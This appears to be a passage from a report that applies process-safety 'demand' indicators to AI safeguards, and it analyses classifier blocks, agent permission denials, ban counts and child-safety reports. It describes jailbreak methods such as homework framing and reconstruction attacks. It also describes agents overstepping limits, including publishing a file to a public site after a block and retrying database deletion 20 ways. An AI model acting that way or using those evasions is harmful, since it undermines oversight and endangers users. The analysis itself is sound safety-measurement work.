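Which events to count depends on what Hopkins calls the level of zoom. A regulator can use the number of deaths in a whole industry to judge how well the industry manages safety, but one site may go many years without a death, so it has to count something more common. The Gulf of Mexico had 39 blowouts from 1992 to 2006, or between two and three a year. Hopkins considers that too few to be a useful measure even for the whole region, and he recommends counting kicks instead.

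His other requirement is that an indicator measure how well the risk controls work. He distinguishes three kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on time |
| Failures found by that activity | Share of alarms that fail the test |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed |

Hopkins prefers to count failures in use, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. He thinks a company should look further back in the chain of events only if these failures are too rare, and then only as far as necessary. A relief valve lift counts as a failure in use, since it means that the pressure control failed. If a vessel's valve lifts only once in ten years, high-pressure alarms would be better to count.

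He uses Chinese coal mines, where he says well over 10,000 miners died each year, to illustrate the danger of judging safety by counting activity. If the mines carried out more safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

Sometimes the quality of a response matters more than the number of demands. On the night of the Macondo blowout, the drillers took about 40 minutes to recognise a kick. About a month earlier, another kick on the same rig had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes. A yearly count would have included that earlier kick as one event among many, but its response time showed that the crew might not close the well quickly enough. The rig's instruments record the data automatically, so Hopkins suggests using response times as an indicator.

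Hopkins also accepts that some warnings are unsuitable for counting. An unusual episode of low temperature preceded an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia. He argues that the low temperature should have been treated as a warning, but such episodes were too rare to calculate a rate from.

The journal *Safety Science* published his paper with replies from researchers and practitioners. As Mazri summarises them, Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson wanted to keep the distinction between leading and lagging, although they defined it differently. Woods and Wreathall thought there were more important things to discuss, and Zwetsloot and others stressed the question of whether indicators help an organisation learn. Dyreborg and Hale also thought that the same indicator can be leading or lagging depending on how people use it.

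Hopkins answered in *Reply to comments* (2009). According to Mazri, he sorted the competing definitions into two groups. In one, an indicator leads or lags relative to a particular safeguard. In the other, leading indicators come before a loss of containment and lagging ones come after it.

Hopkins's tests can show whether a control is getting worse, but not how much more likely a disaster has become. He largely assumes that better results on such indicators mean better process safety. That assumption is reasonable for a relief valve, where the accident formula links the two, but less certain for a mixed total of leaks, trips and overdue tests.

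Mazri offers a more modest test that a single site could carry out, which is to compare its maintenance record with failures of the maintained equipment rather than with explosions. Similarly, a plant could check whether repairing its control valves reduces the number of relief valve lifts. Lifts happen often enough to count, so this could establish one link in the chain.

### When more reports are good news

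Recorded losses of containment at Texas City rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If the releases were independent, chance would very rarely produce such a large increase. Hopkins takes it as a sign that safety was getting worse, and the 2005 explosion makes that plausible. But the figures alone could also mean that staff had begun to record more of the leaks.

CCPS says companies have found that near-miss reports rise after they introduce a reporting programme, and that this is a good sign at first because staff notice more problems and are more willing to report them. CCPS considers it quite possible for serious releases to fall while near-miss reports rise.

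The number of reports is the number of demands multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a plant has 100 demands a year and staff report 30% of them:

| | Demands | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Better reporting, same danger | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Same reporting, more danger | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Better reporting, less danger | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The second and third cases look identical in the reports, and in the last case reports rise by a third although demands have halved.

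Comparing staff reports with an automatic log can show whether demands have become more frequent or staff are reporting more of them. Some companies told CSB investigators that their computers send each alarm straight to a database. If staff reports double while the number of logged alarms stays level, reporting has improved. If both double, demands have probably become more frequent, unless engineers have lowered the alarm settings or the plant has been running for more hours.

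If there is no complete log, the total number of demands can be estimated from two partial ones. Suppose operators report 40 valve lifts and the maintenance records list 30, of which 20 also appear in the operators' reports. The operators reported two-thirds of the lifts in the maintenance records, so their 40 reports probably represent about two-thirds of all lifts, which would make the total about 60. This assumes that the two records miss lifts independently. If both tend to miss short lifts at night, the true number is higher.

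The mix of events also helps show whether a rise in the count comes from better reporting. Better reporting should mostly add minor events that people used to ignore, and few that nobody could miss, such as a complete shutdown of the plant. Timing helps too, since a jump in the month after a training course is probably due to the course. Mazri suggests that a company trying to raise awareness of incidents could use the number of reports to judge whether that effort is working, without treating the number as a measure of accident risk.

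### Why one site cannot validate its own indicator

Even a plant with a perfect log of demands would struggle to show that they predict its accidents. Suppose it has a serious accident once every ten years on average. Then its demand rate doubles, and its accident rate doubles too. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, these are the chances for the next ten years:

| Serious accidents in ten years | If the accident rate had not changed | If it has doubled |
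|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% |

The plant has a 41% chance of having no more than one accident, and its managers could easily take such a low count as proof that the rise in demands was harmless. If its accident rate had not changed, it would still have a 26% chance of two or more accidents. The plant would need roughly 90 years of data at the higher rate to have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need even more if it did not know its earlier accident rate exactly.

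Including less serious events shortens the wait for enough data, but changes in the rate can still be hard to detect. A RAND Corporation statistician who studied Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for the CSB found that at many sites with 500 to 1,000 workers, the yearly rate would have to roughly double before the change could be distinguished from chance.

Pooling records from many sites gives much faster results. Suppose 50 sites each average 0.1 accidents a year, and another 50, with demands twice as frequent, each average 0.2. Together they have about 15 accidents a year, so three and a half years of records would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

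But the sites have to be comparable. Suppose some plants set their trips cautiously low and others set them high. In this invented example, weak pressure control doubles both demands and accidents at each type of plant:

| Trip setting | Pressure control | Demands per year | Accidents per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 10 | 5 |
| Low | Weak | 20 | 10 |
| High | Good | 2 | 10 |
| High | Weak | 4 | 20 |

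If the four groups are the same size, plants with ten or more demands a year average 7.5 accidents a century, while those with fewer than five average 15. An analyst who pooled the plants without knowing their trip settings would conclude that demands make a plant safer.

Analysts can adjust for some differences between sites. To compare kicks across wells, Hopkins suggests an index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity, based on features such as water depth and the number of steel casings. Chemical plants differ in many more ways, and analysts can adjust only for recorded differences.

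A better approach is to compare each site with its own past, checking whether accidents were more common in years when its demand rate was well above its usual level, and then combine the results across sites. Differences in design matter less in this comparison, provided that each site keeps its trip settings and reporting rules the same. It needs more data, though, because demand rates are close to normal at most sites in most years. If demands and accident risk both double in one year out of ten, detecting the link would take about 100 serious accidents, or nine years of records from 100 sites. For a disaster expected once in 1,000 years at each site, the same test would take about 900 years of records from those 100 sites.

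## What would count as one demand on an AI safeguard?

AI developers would not have to wait centuries for enough demands. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard classifier on a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. The classifier rejected 0.05% of the queries, or 500 in every million. But a developer still has to decide what to count, because queries can be blocked at several points, one person can cause dozens of blocks, and most blocks may be false alarms.

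### One harmful request

Suppose a user asks a model outright for instructions for making a nerve agent. The model has an input classifier in front of it and an output classifier behind it, and the input classifier blocks the request. The log shows that somebody sent a harmful request, but not whether the model would have refused it.

Next, the user presents the question as chemistry homework. This version gets past the input classifier, but the model refuses. The inner layer worked, so there is no demand on the output classifier. Refusals are harder to count than blocks because a refusal is ordinary text in the model's answer, and the developer needs another program to recognise it.

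On the third try, the user scatters pieces of the question through a computer program and tells the model to put them together. Cunningham and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack and found that it could get past an earlier input classifier. The model starts to answer, and the output classifier cuts it off. This is the clearest demand of the three because the inner layer failed. It also shows that the input classifier missed a harmful request.

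Newer classifiers check both input and output. The exchange classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. Its log should record when it blocked the exchange, because only a block partway through the answer shows that the model had started to comply.

Their final system also works in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity, and takes little compute to run, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, or about 110 escalations for every refusal. An escalation is more like a high-pressure alarm than a relief valve opening, so developers should log escalations separately and count a demand only when the system makes a final decision to block.

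### One risky agent action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. A report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the action and asked the user what to do next.

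The agent could have chosen a safer route, which would have left no block to count. Once it chose the public site, several layers could have stopped it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules set by the user or company, and a rule against that site would have blocked the upload before the classifier reviewed it. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project then go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. If a command runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, Claude Code also checks each network connection against a list of approved hosts. The same attempted leak could therefore appear in the log as a broken rule, a denied permission or a refused connection, depending on how the customer set up the agent.

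OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can record one attempt twice. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the sandbox blocks a network request, it can go to a separate reviewer agent. If the reviewer also denies it, the log contains both a refused connection and a denial for the same action.

Most actions that run into the sandbox's limits are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of them. Counting all 720 would overstate the number of demands about a hundredfold, even if all seven denials were correct.

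| Entry in the log | What happened | Demand on an outer layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Input block | A classifier rejected a request before the model answered | Yes, if the request was harmful |
| Refusal | The model declined to help | No, the inner layer worked |
| Output block | A classifier stopped the model's answer | Yes, if the answer was harmful |
| Denied permission | A rule or reviewer stopped an agent's action | Yes, if the action was dangerous |
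| Refused connection | A network limit stopped an agent | Yes, if the connection would have done harm |

A harmful request that every classifier misses is also a demand, just as CCPS counts a valid signal to a shutdown device even if the device fails to respond. Missed requests don't appear in a log of blocks, but a developer that knows its classifiers' catch rate can estimate the total number of demands. If classifiers catch 95% of harmful requests and reviewers confirm 950 blocks, there were probably about 1,000 demands.

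### Requests, conversations, accounts and campaigns

The user in the example made three attempts in one conversation. Suppose a group runs five accounts, each account has four conversations, and each conversation has three blocked requests. The developer could report 60 blocked requests, 20 conversations, five accounts or one campaign.

Counting blocked requests shows how often the classifiers intervene, while counting accounts comes closer to showing how many people are behind those requests. Campaigns may be the most meaningful unit, but a campaign can be counted only after someone works out that its accounts belong together, so the number of known campaigns depends on how much the developer investigates.

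The best solution is to store every attempt with its conversation and account, so that analysts can group attempts later. For a headline figure, a good compromise is to count all the attempts in one conversation, or one session for an agent, as a single demand. This groups immediate retries together and requires no investigation. However, if someone seeks two unrelated harmful things in one conversation, that should count as two demands.

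When two layers respond to the same attempt, the log should have an entry for each, with a shared identifier. The attempt then counts toward each layer's demand rate, but only once toward the overall total. This matters when agents delegate work to other agents. Claude Code's classifier reviews a delegated task before it starts, while it runs and when it finishes, so one bad instruction could produce several entries.

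Mixing units can make a safeguard appear to have improved more than it did. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with the newer system's 0.05% and reports an 87% drop. But the 0.05% is a share of queries, not conversations. If conversations averaged eight queries and blocks fell at random, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a block, which is close to the earlier 0.38%.

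Cunningham and colleagues also report that a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from that to 0.05% is about 30%. This comparison is also imperfect, because they had recalibrated the older design.

The same gap appears with agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a team at one customer that found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. The two figures are compatible because, at 0.4% per action, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

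### Twenty retries by one agent

Suppose an agent tries to delete a shared database, the classifier denies it, and the agent tries 19 other ways of deleting the same database. If the count is meant to show whether the agent's training is still working, all 20 attempts should count as one demand, because they follow from one bad decision. If each attempt counted separately, one agent that kept retrying would look the same as 20 agents that each tried once.

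All 20 attempts matter for estimating the chance of harm. Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would succeed about 98% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the classifier might well repeat a mistake or a correct denial. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

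Both companies limit retries. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI interrupts Codex's turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. In the example, a limit of three tries lowers the chance of at least one success from 98% to 43%.

These limits also affect the counts, because an agent that would have tried 20 times leaves only three denials if the software stops it at three. The limits can change between versions. In Anthropic's engineering account, a run ends after repeated denials if no user is present. In its current documentation, the software blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so the same agent could now record more denials per run, although the number of sessions with a denial would hardly change.

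A retry should mean another attempt at the same outcome. After a denial, Codex is told not to pursue that outcome through a workaround, and either to continue by a materially safer route or to ask the user. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask after the other three. An agent that gives up on the database and then tries to publish a password places a second demand on the safeguard.

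Some denials should not count as demands. Claude Code blocks an action as a precaution when Anthropic's server is meant to review it but returns no verdict. If such blocks counted as demands, a network fault could look like a rise in dangerous behaviour. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

### Choosing a denominator

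A demand rate also needs a measure of exposure. In an invented example, a company's agents receive 280 correct denials in one month and 560 in the next, after employees start giving them longer tasks.

| Denominator | First month | Second month | Change in denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | Doubles |
| Requests | 20,000 | 20,000 | Doubles |
| Agent hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | None |
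| Agent actions | 400,000 | 1,200,000 | Falls by a third |

The rate per action best shows whether the agents have become more inclined to do dangerous things, since every action is an opportunity to go wrong. By that measure they have improved. But the company still faces twice as many dangerous attempts, and if the classifier misses a constant share of them, twice as many get through. Any report of a demand rate should therefore include the total number of demands.

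What counts as one action can change too. Claude Code's classifier treats several commands joined in one line as a single action. In another mode, it reviews a whole program once, not each step separately. If a new model combines more steps, the number of actions falls even though the agents do the same work. Agent hours are a useful check, although a faster model does more in an hour.

The number of reviewed actions is a poor denominator for a denial rate because it depends on which actions customers choose to have reviewed. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of 720 reviewed actions, or about 1%, but only 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI advises customers to let common, safe tasks run without review. If a customer did this and halved the number of reviews, the same seven denials would be almost 2% of reviewed actions, even though the agent had not changed.

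For chatbots, the natural denominator is the number of requests, but the number of accounts helps to interpret the result. A hundred blocked requests from one account give the same rate per request as one blocked request from each of a hundred accounts.

### Why most blocks may be false alarms

Suppose a service receives a billion requests, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

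| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,500 | 499,995 | 509,495 |
| Harmful requests double | 19,000 | 499,990 | 518,990 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.06% | 9,500 | 599,994 | 609,494 |

At the start, less than 2% of the blocks stop harmful requests. If harmful requests double, the total number of blocks rises by only about 2%. If the false-positive rate goes from 0.05% to 0.06%, the total rises by about 20%, even though the danger hasn't increased.

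With so many blocks, a 2% rise would be far larger than chance could explain. But a 0.001 percentage point increase in the false-positive rate would produce the same rise. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the total mixes real demands with errors.

Changes of this size happen in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of production queries that four versions of their safeguard refused:

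| Version | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt older design | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% |

Switching from the third version to the fourth would raise the number of blocks by 39% on the same traffic. Anyone plotting total blocks without knowing about the switch could mistake it for a wave of attacks. To avoid this, a developer can run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and measure the difference.

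The more direct solution is to check a random sample of the blocks. In the example, reviewers who check 5,000 blocks should find about 93 that stopped harmful requests at the start and 183 after harmful requests double, an unmistakable difference. If they check only 1,000, they should find about 19 and then 37, so they would usually notice the change but could miss it.

The reviewers have to be accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add about ten false cases to the 19 real ones in a sample of 1,000. They also need to apply the same standard each month, or the count will rise and fall with their opinions.

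### Measured error rates

Nobody outside a developer knows the true share of harmful requests, and published error rates don't always separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of all queries refused and don't report checking how many refusals were mistakes. In its summary, Anthropic calls the same figure a refusal rate on harmless queries. If only one query in 100,000 were harmful, the two rates would be nearly identical, because at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. If every refusal were correct, about one query in 2,000 would be harmful.

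A classifier's PFD is its miss rate, which depends heavily on the test. Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers with automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Against the model alone, 86% of them succeeded, and with classifiers added, 4.4% did. For attacks that the model would have let through, the classifiers' PFD was therefore about 0.05 (4.4 ÷ 86), five times that of the good relief valve in the earlier examples.

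The newer system has no comparable figure from production. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack it about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,700 hours, and they found one serious weakness, which they defined as a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This does not imply a PFD of 1 in 198,000, because many attempts were steps towards finding a method, and a method that works can be used again.

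For agents, the 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 real actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a later Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. In later tests for Anthropic using synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

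| Safeguard | Blocked in ordinary use | Missed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, per conversation | About 5% of jailbreaks that beat the model |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real actions, 11% of planted commands, 7% of synthetic attacks |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of reviewed actions, right or wrong | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

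An overeager action, such as deleting files that only seemed to be in the way, goes further than the user wanted. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Codex's reviewer is much better at catching injections than overeager actions, so its overall miss rate would depend on the proportion of each.

The developers ran or commissioned all of these tests except the Apollo attacks. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent was allowed to do were deliberately ambiguous. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the classifier doesn't review some file edits. Ambiguous tasks may be rarer in normal use, but the miss rate depends heavily on the choice of test.

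False alarms would probably outnumber real demands for agents too. A classifier with a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate would be right in about 2% of its blocks if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and in about 17% if one in 1,000 is. A developer therefore can't tell from the error rates alone how many of its blocks were real demands.

### A minimum record for one demand

A useful record needs six pieces of information. The right-hand column shows how a developer might record the attempt to publish a report on a public site. The details that Anthropic didn't publish are invented.

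| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Which safeguard acted, and at what stage | Permission classifier, before the upload |
| Unit | The attempt, its session and account, and any earlier tries | First attempt in session 481 |
| Verified | Real, false alarm, unchecked or no verdict | Real, confirmed by a reviewer |
| Severity | The likely harm if the safeguard had failed | 6 out of 10 |
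| Version | The safeguard, its rules and the agent | Classifier 12, rules 7, agent 5 |
| Exposure | Total requests, accounts, actions and hours under that version | 2 million actions that week |

Anthropic has used a severity scale that would fit. In a study of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model graded harm from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible change confined to the user's workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This is also worth recording, because deleting a database unprompted is a different problem from deleting it on instructions.

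Much of the other information is already available. Anthropic lets companies export records that link each prompt to the agent's actions and the permission decisions about them. One of its documented log formats records whether each decision was to accept or reject, and whether it came from a user, a setting or a customer's own script. OpenAI (2026) offers logs of Codex's approval decisions and of allowed and refused network connections, and uses them to track how often its own network limits block the agent.

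Verification is the hardest part, because someone has to judge whether the block was right. Claude Code's exported traces omit prompt text and command details unless the company turns them on. Without them, a company can count its denials, but a reviewer has little basis for telling a real demand from a false alarm.

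## What do AI developers publish about blocked requests and disrupted misuse?

Outsiders can see only a small part of such a record. When Anthropic introduced its Transparency Hub, a website with figures on how it enforces its rules, it listed five things it would count: banned accounts, appeals against bans, successful appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for user data. The list did not include blocked requests. OpenAI's similar web page, *Trust & transparency*, gives figures for child-safety reports and government requests.

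Both companies, like Google, also publish threat reports about people they caught misusing their models. Most of the public numbers therefore show what a company did about certain users rather than how often a safeguard had to act.

### Which figures count demands?

A blocked request is a demand on an outer layer if the request was harmful. Bans, disrupted operations and reports to the authorities are responses, which may follow a request that a classifier blocked or misuse that the developer discovered months after the model had helped.

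Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It can ban an account for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for logging in from an unsupported country may never have sent a harmful request. In other cases, a ban could follow a single blocked request or hundreds that the model answered.

A single disrupted operation can include refusals, answers and bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced material for covert campaigns on social media. One group asked for comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and ChatGPT supplied them. It refused the same group's request for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The second group asked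 for a concept for a system to monitor people's opinions online. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but no advice on collecting it for surveillance.

The refusals are cases where the inner layer worked. The comments and cartoons got through, and OpenAI banned the accounts later. OpenAI describes no case in which a separate classifier cut off an answer. A request for a short comment about electricity prices looks harmless by itself, so a classifier that judges one request at a time has little evidence of misuse. Investigators could recognise the campaign only by looking at many requests and at the social media accounts that posted the results.

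An operation like this therefore consists mostly of misuse that the safeguards did not stop. In the process industry's terms, it is closer to a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release than to a Tier 3 demand.

Google's threat reports cover an even wider mix of cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models, on the group's own research and on the work of Mandiant, Google's firm for investigating break-ins. A case that Mandiant finds on a victim's computers may have nothing to do with Gemini's safeguards. In a summary of the May edition, Google lists three defences for Gemini: classifiers, protections within the model and disabling malicious accounts. A useful log would count the actions of each one separately.

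The same summary describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to use a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes that the attacker developed it with AI and planned to use it widely, and that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. If so, this was a near miss, but the defence that worked was an investigation, so the case provides little evidence of how often classifiers have to act.

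### The newest published figures

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives OpenAI's running total of disrupted operations. The table also includes two rates from research papers that appeared earlier, one by Cunningham and colleagues on Claude and one by Trębacz and colleagues on Codex. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation.

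| Publisher | What it counts | Period | Number | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned accounts | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | None |
| Anthropic | Overturned bans | January to June 2026 | 42,000 | 398,000 appeals |
| Anthropic | Reports to NCMEC | January to June 2026 | 15,079 | None |
| OpenAI | Reports to NCMEC | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | None |
| OpenAI | Disrupted networks | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 | None |
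| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of AI | May 2026 edition | Individual cases | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Refused queries to one Claude model | One month | 0.05% | All queries |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Denied agent actions | Illustrative snapshot | 7 | 10,000 actions |

Only the last two rows measure how often a safeguard acted relative to use. Both include an unknown number of false alarms, but they are much closer to a demand rate than the rows above.

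The Codex snapshot is the closest of these to a Tier 3 log, but it is only an illustration. OpenAI would need to repeat the count at regular intervals to learn whether denials were becoming more common.

### Explaining an eightfold rise in bans

Anthropic's count of banned accounts now covers four half-years, which is long enough to try reading it as a warning sign.

| Period | Banned accounts | Change from previous period |
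|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | Down 37% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | Up 110% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | Up 686% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about three and a half times as many accounts as in the previous 18 months combined. That increase is too large to be random variation, but it is hard to interpret because at least four other things can produce a change of that size.

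The first is growth. If people misuse Claude at a constant rate, the number of bans rises with the number of accounts. Anthropic gives no number of accounts beside its bans, so a reader has to try several possibilities:

| Growth in accounts since the previous half-year | Bans per account |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9 times as high |
| Doubled | 3.9 times as high |
| Quadrupled | 2.0 times as high |
| Eightfold | Unchanged |

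The number of bans depends just as much on detection. If the number of accounts doubled and Anthropic went from catching a fifth of the people who broke its rules to four-fifths, bans would rise eightfold with no change in how people behave. Better detection would be good news, just as a rise in near-miss reports can be at a chemical plant.

The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) referred only to violations of its Usage Policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The new wording alone cannot explain the latest jump, because it already applied when the count was 1.45 million. But Anthropic may have begun to enforce those rules more strictly in 2026, and a breakdown of bans by reason would show whether it did.

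Finally, one person who opens a new account after each ban can add several to the total number of banned accounts, and a group that registers accounts automatically can add thousands. If Anthropic bans such accounts as soon as they appear, that total may rise steeply while the number of harmful requests stays level or falls.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic banned more people by mistake. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, equal to about 4% of the appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. Mistakes may therefore have become more common, although the percentage would also rise if reviewers became more generous.

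The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum count of mistakes, since many wrongly banned users never appeal. If the users who appealed were typical of all banned users, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistaken. The real number is probably lower, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal. Even 1.2 million mistakes would leave more than ten million other bans, seven times the total for the previous half-year. So mistakes explain little of the rise, provided that Anthropic's reviewers usually decide appeals correctly.

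The series therefore shows that enforcement expanded enormously in early 2026, but not whether the average user became more likely to misuse Claude or whether the classifiers faced more harmful requests. Likewise, the 37% fall in early 2025, taken alone, could mean that misuse declined or that Anthropic caught less of it.

### Child-safety reports

Reports to NCMEC are more clearly defined because US federal law requires them. A US company must report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking when it becomes aware of them on its services. A company that searches harder will therefore usually have more to report.

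OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The number of separate cases is smaller because, according to OpenAI's account of the 2025 figures, it may send several reports about one user or image, and the total includes follow-up reports.

OpenAI's reports averaged about one image or video each in both periods. That average would have fallen if OpenAI had started splitting the same material into more reports, so splitting does not explain the rise. The rise could still come from more users, better detection, more repeated material or more abuse.

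Anthropic divides its 15,079 reports by how it found the material. In 12,614 cases, or 84%, an uploaded file matched a hash, or digital fingerprint, of known abuse material. A classifier identified new material in another 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254.

This breakdown is useful because hash matches and classifier detections can change for different reasons. Hash matches are rarely false alarms, but their number depends on the list of known files. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts NCMEC's shared list at more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. If the list grows, a company will find more matches among the same uploads. Classifier detections may jump when the company installs a new version of the classifier.

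OpenAI and Anthropic have different products and different numbers of users, and neither company's total comes with a measure of exposure, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's problem is eight times as large as Anthropic's.

In *The Work Never Stops*, its first look at the 2025 data, NCMEC (2026) counted more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. About 1.1 million came from one company, Amazon AI Services, and concerned possible abuse material in datasets for training AI models. Like the thin pipes that inspectors find at a refinery, these reports matter but are not demands, because nobody had sent a model a harmful request. Treating the combined total as a count of demands would therefore greatly overstate them.

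NCMEC sorts the reports from other companies by what happened:

| Type of report in 2025, without Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altered abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | More than 133,000 |
| Users tried to generate abuse material from images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Companies found abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
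| Users generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | About 3,000 |

The 30,000 attempts are the closest to demands on a safeguard, and they make up only about 2% of the 1.5 million. Dividing the 7,000 reports of finished material by the 30,000 attempts would not give a valid estimate of the probability of failure on demand, because the two numbers do not describe the same set of requests. Someone who possesses such an image may have made it with a different company's tool, or with one that has no safeguards.

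Many reports also lack the details that would make them useful to others. More than half of the 2025 reports from Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Elon Musk's X.AI did not contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026, but better reports might not change the number of reports.

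A change in the law can sharply change the number of reports. In 2024, the US REPORT Act extended companies' reporting duty to enticement and child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC, trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of that year to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the Act and regards the higher figure as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had under-reported, so the increase in reports does not show that trafficking itself rose tenfold.

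### What a disrupted operation counts

OpenAI's total of over 40 networks in 20 months averages about two a month. The total includes only networks that OpenAI both disrupted and reported, so it depends on how many investigations the company carries out and which ones it publishes. Operators may also return after a ban. The October 2025 report describes the return of a suspected Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other companies' models. OpenAI could see only the part of this work done in ChatGPT.

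The number of operations does not measure their size. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of accounts linked to Russia and Iran. It did not disclose the number of accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The Iranian operation would add only one to a count of operations, and it might not appear in a log of blocked requests.

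The Russian group is an even clearer example. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for its superiors. A classifier would have little reason to block a request to polish a work report. Yet this was the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across. The operators posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured a divisive nationalist leader. Polish media covered the story, and a member of the European Parliament responded.

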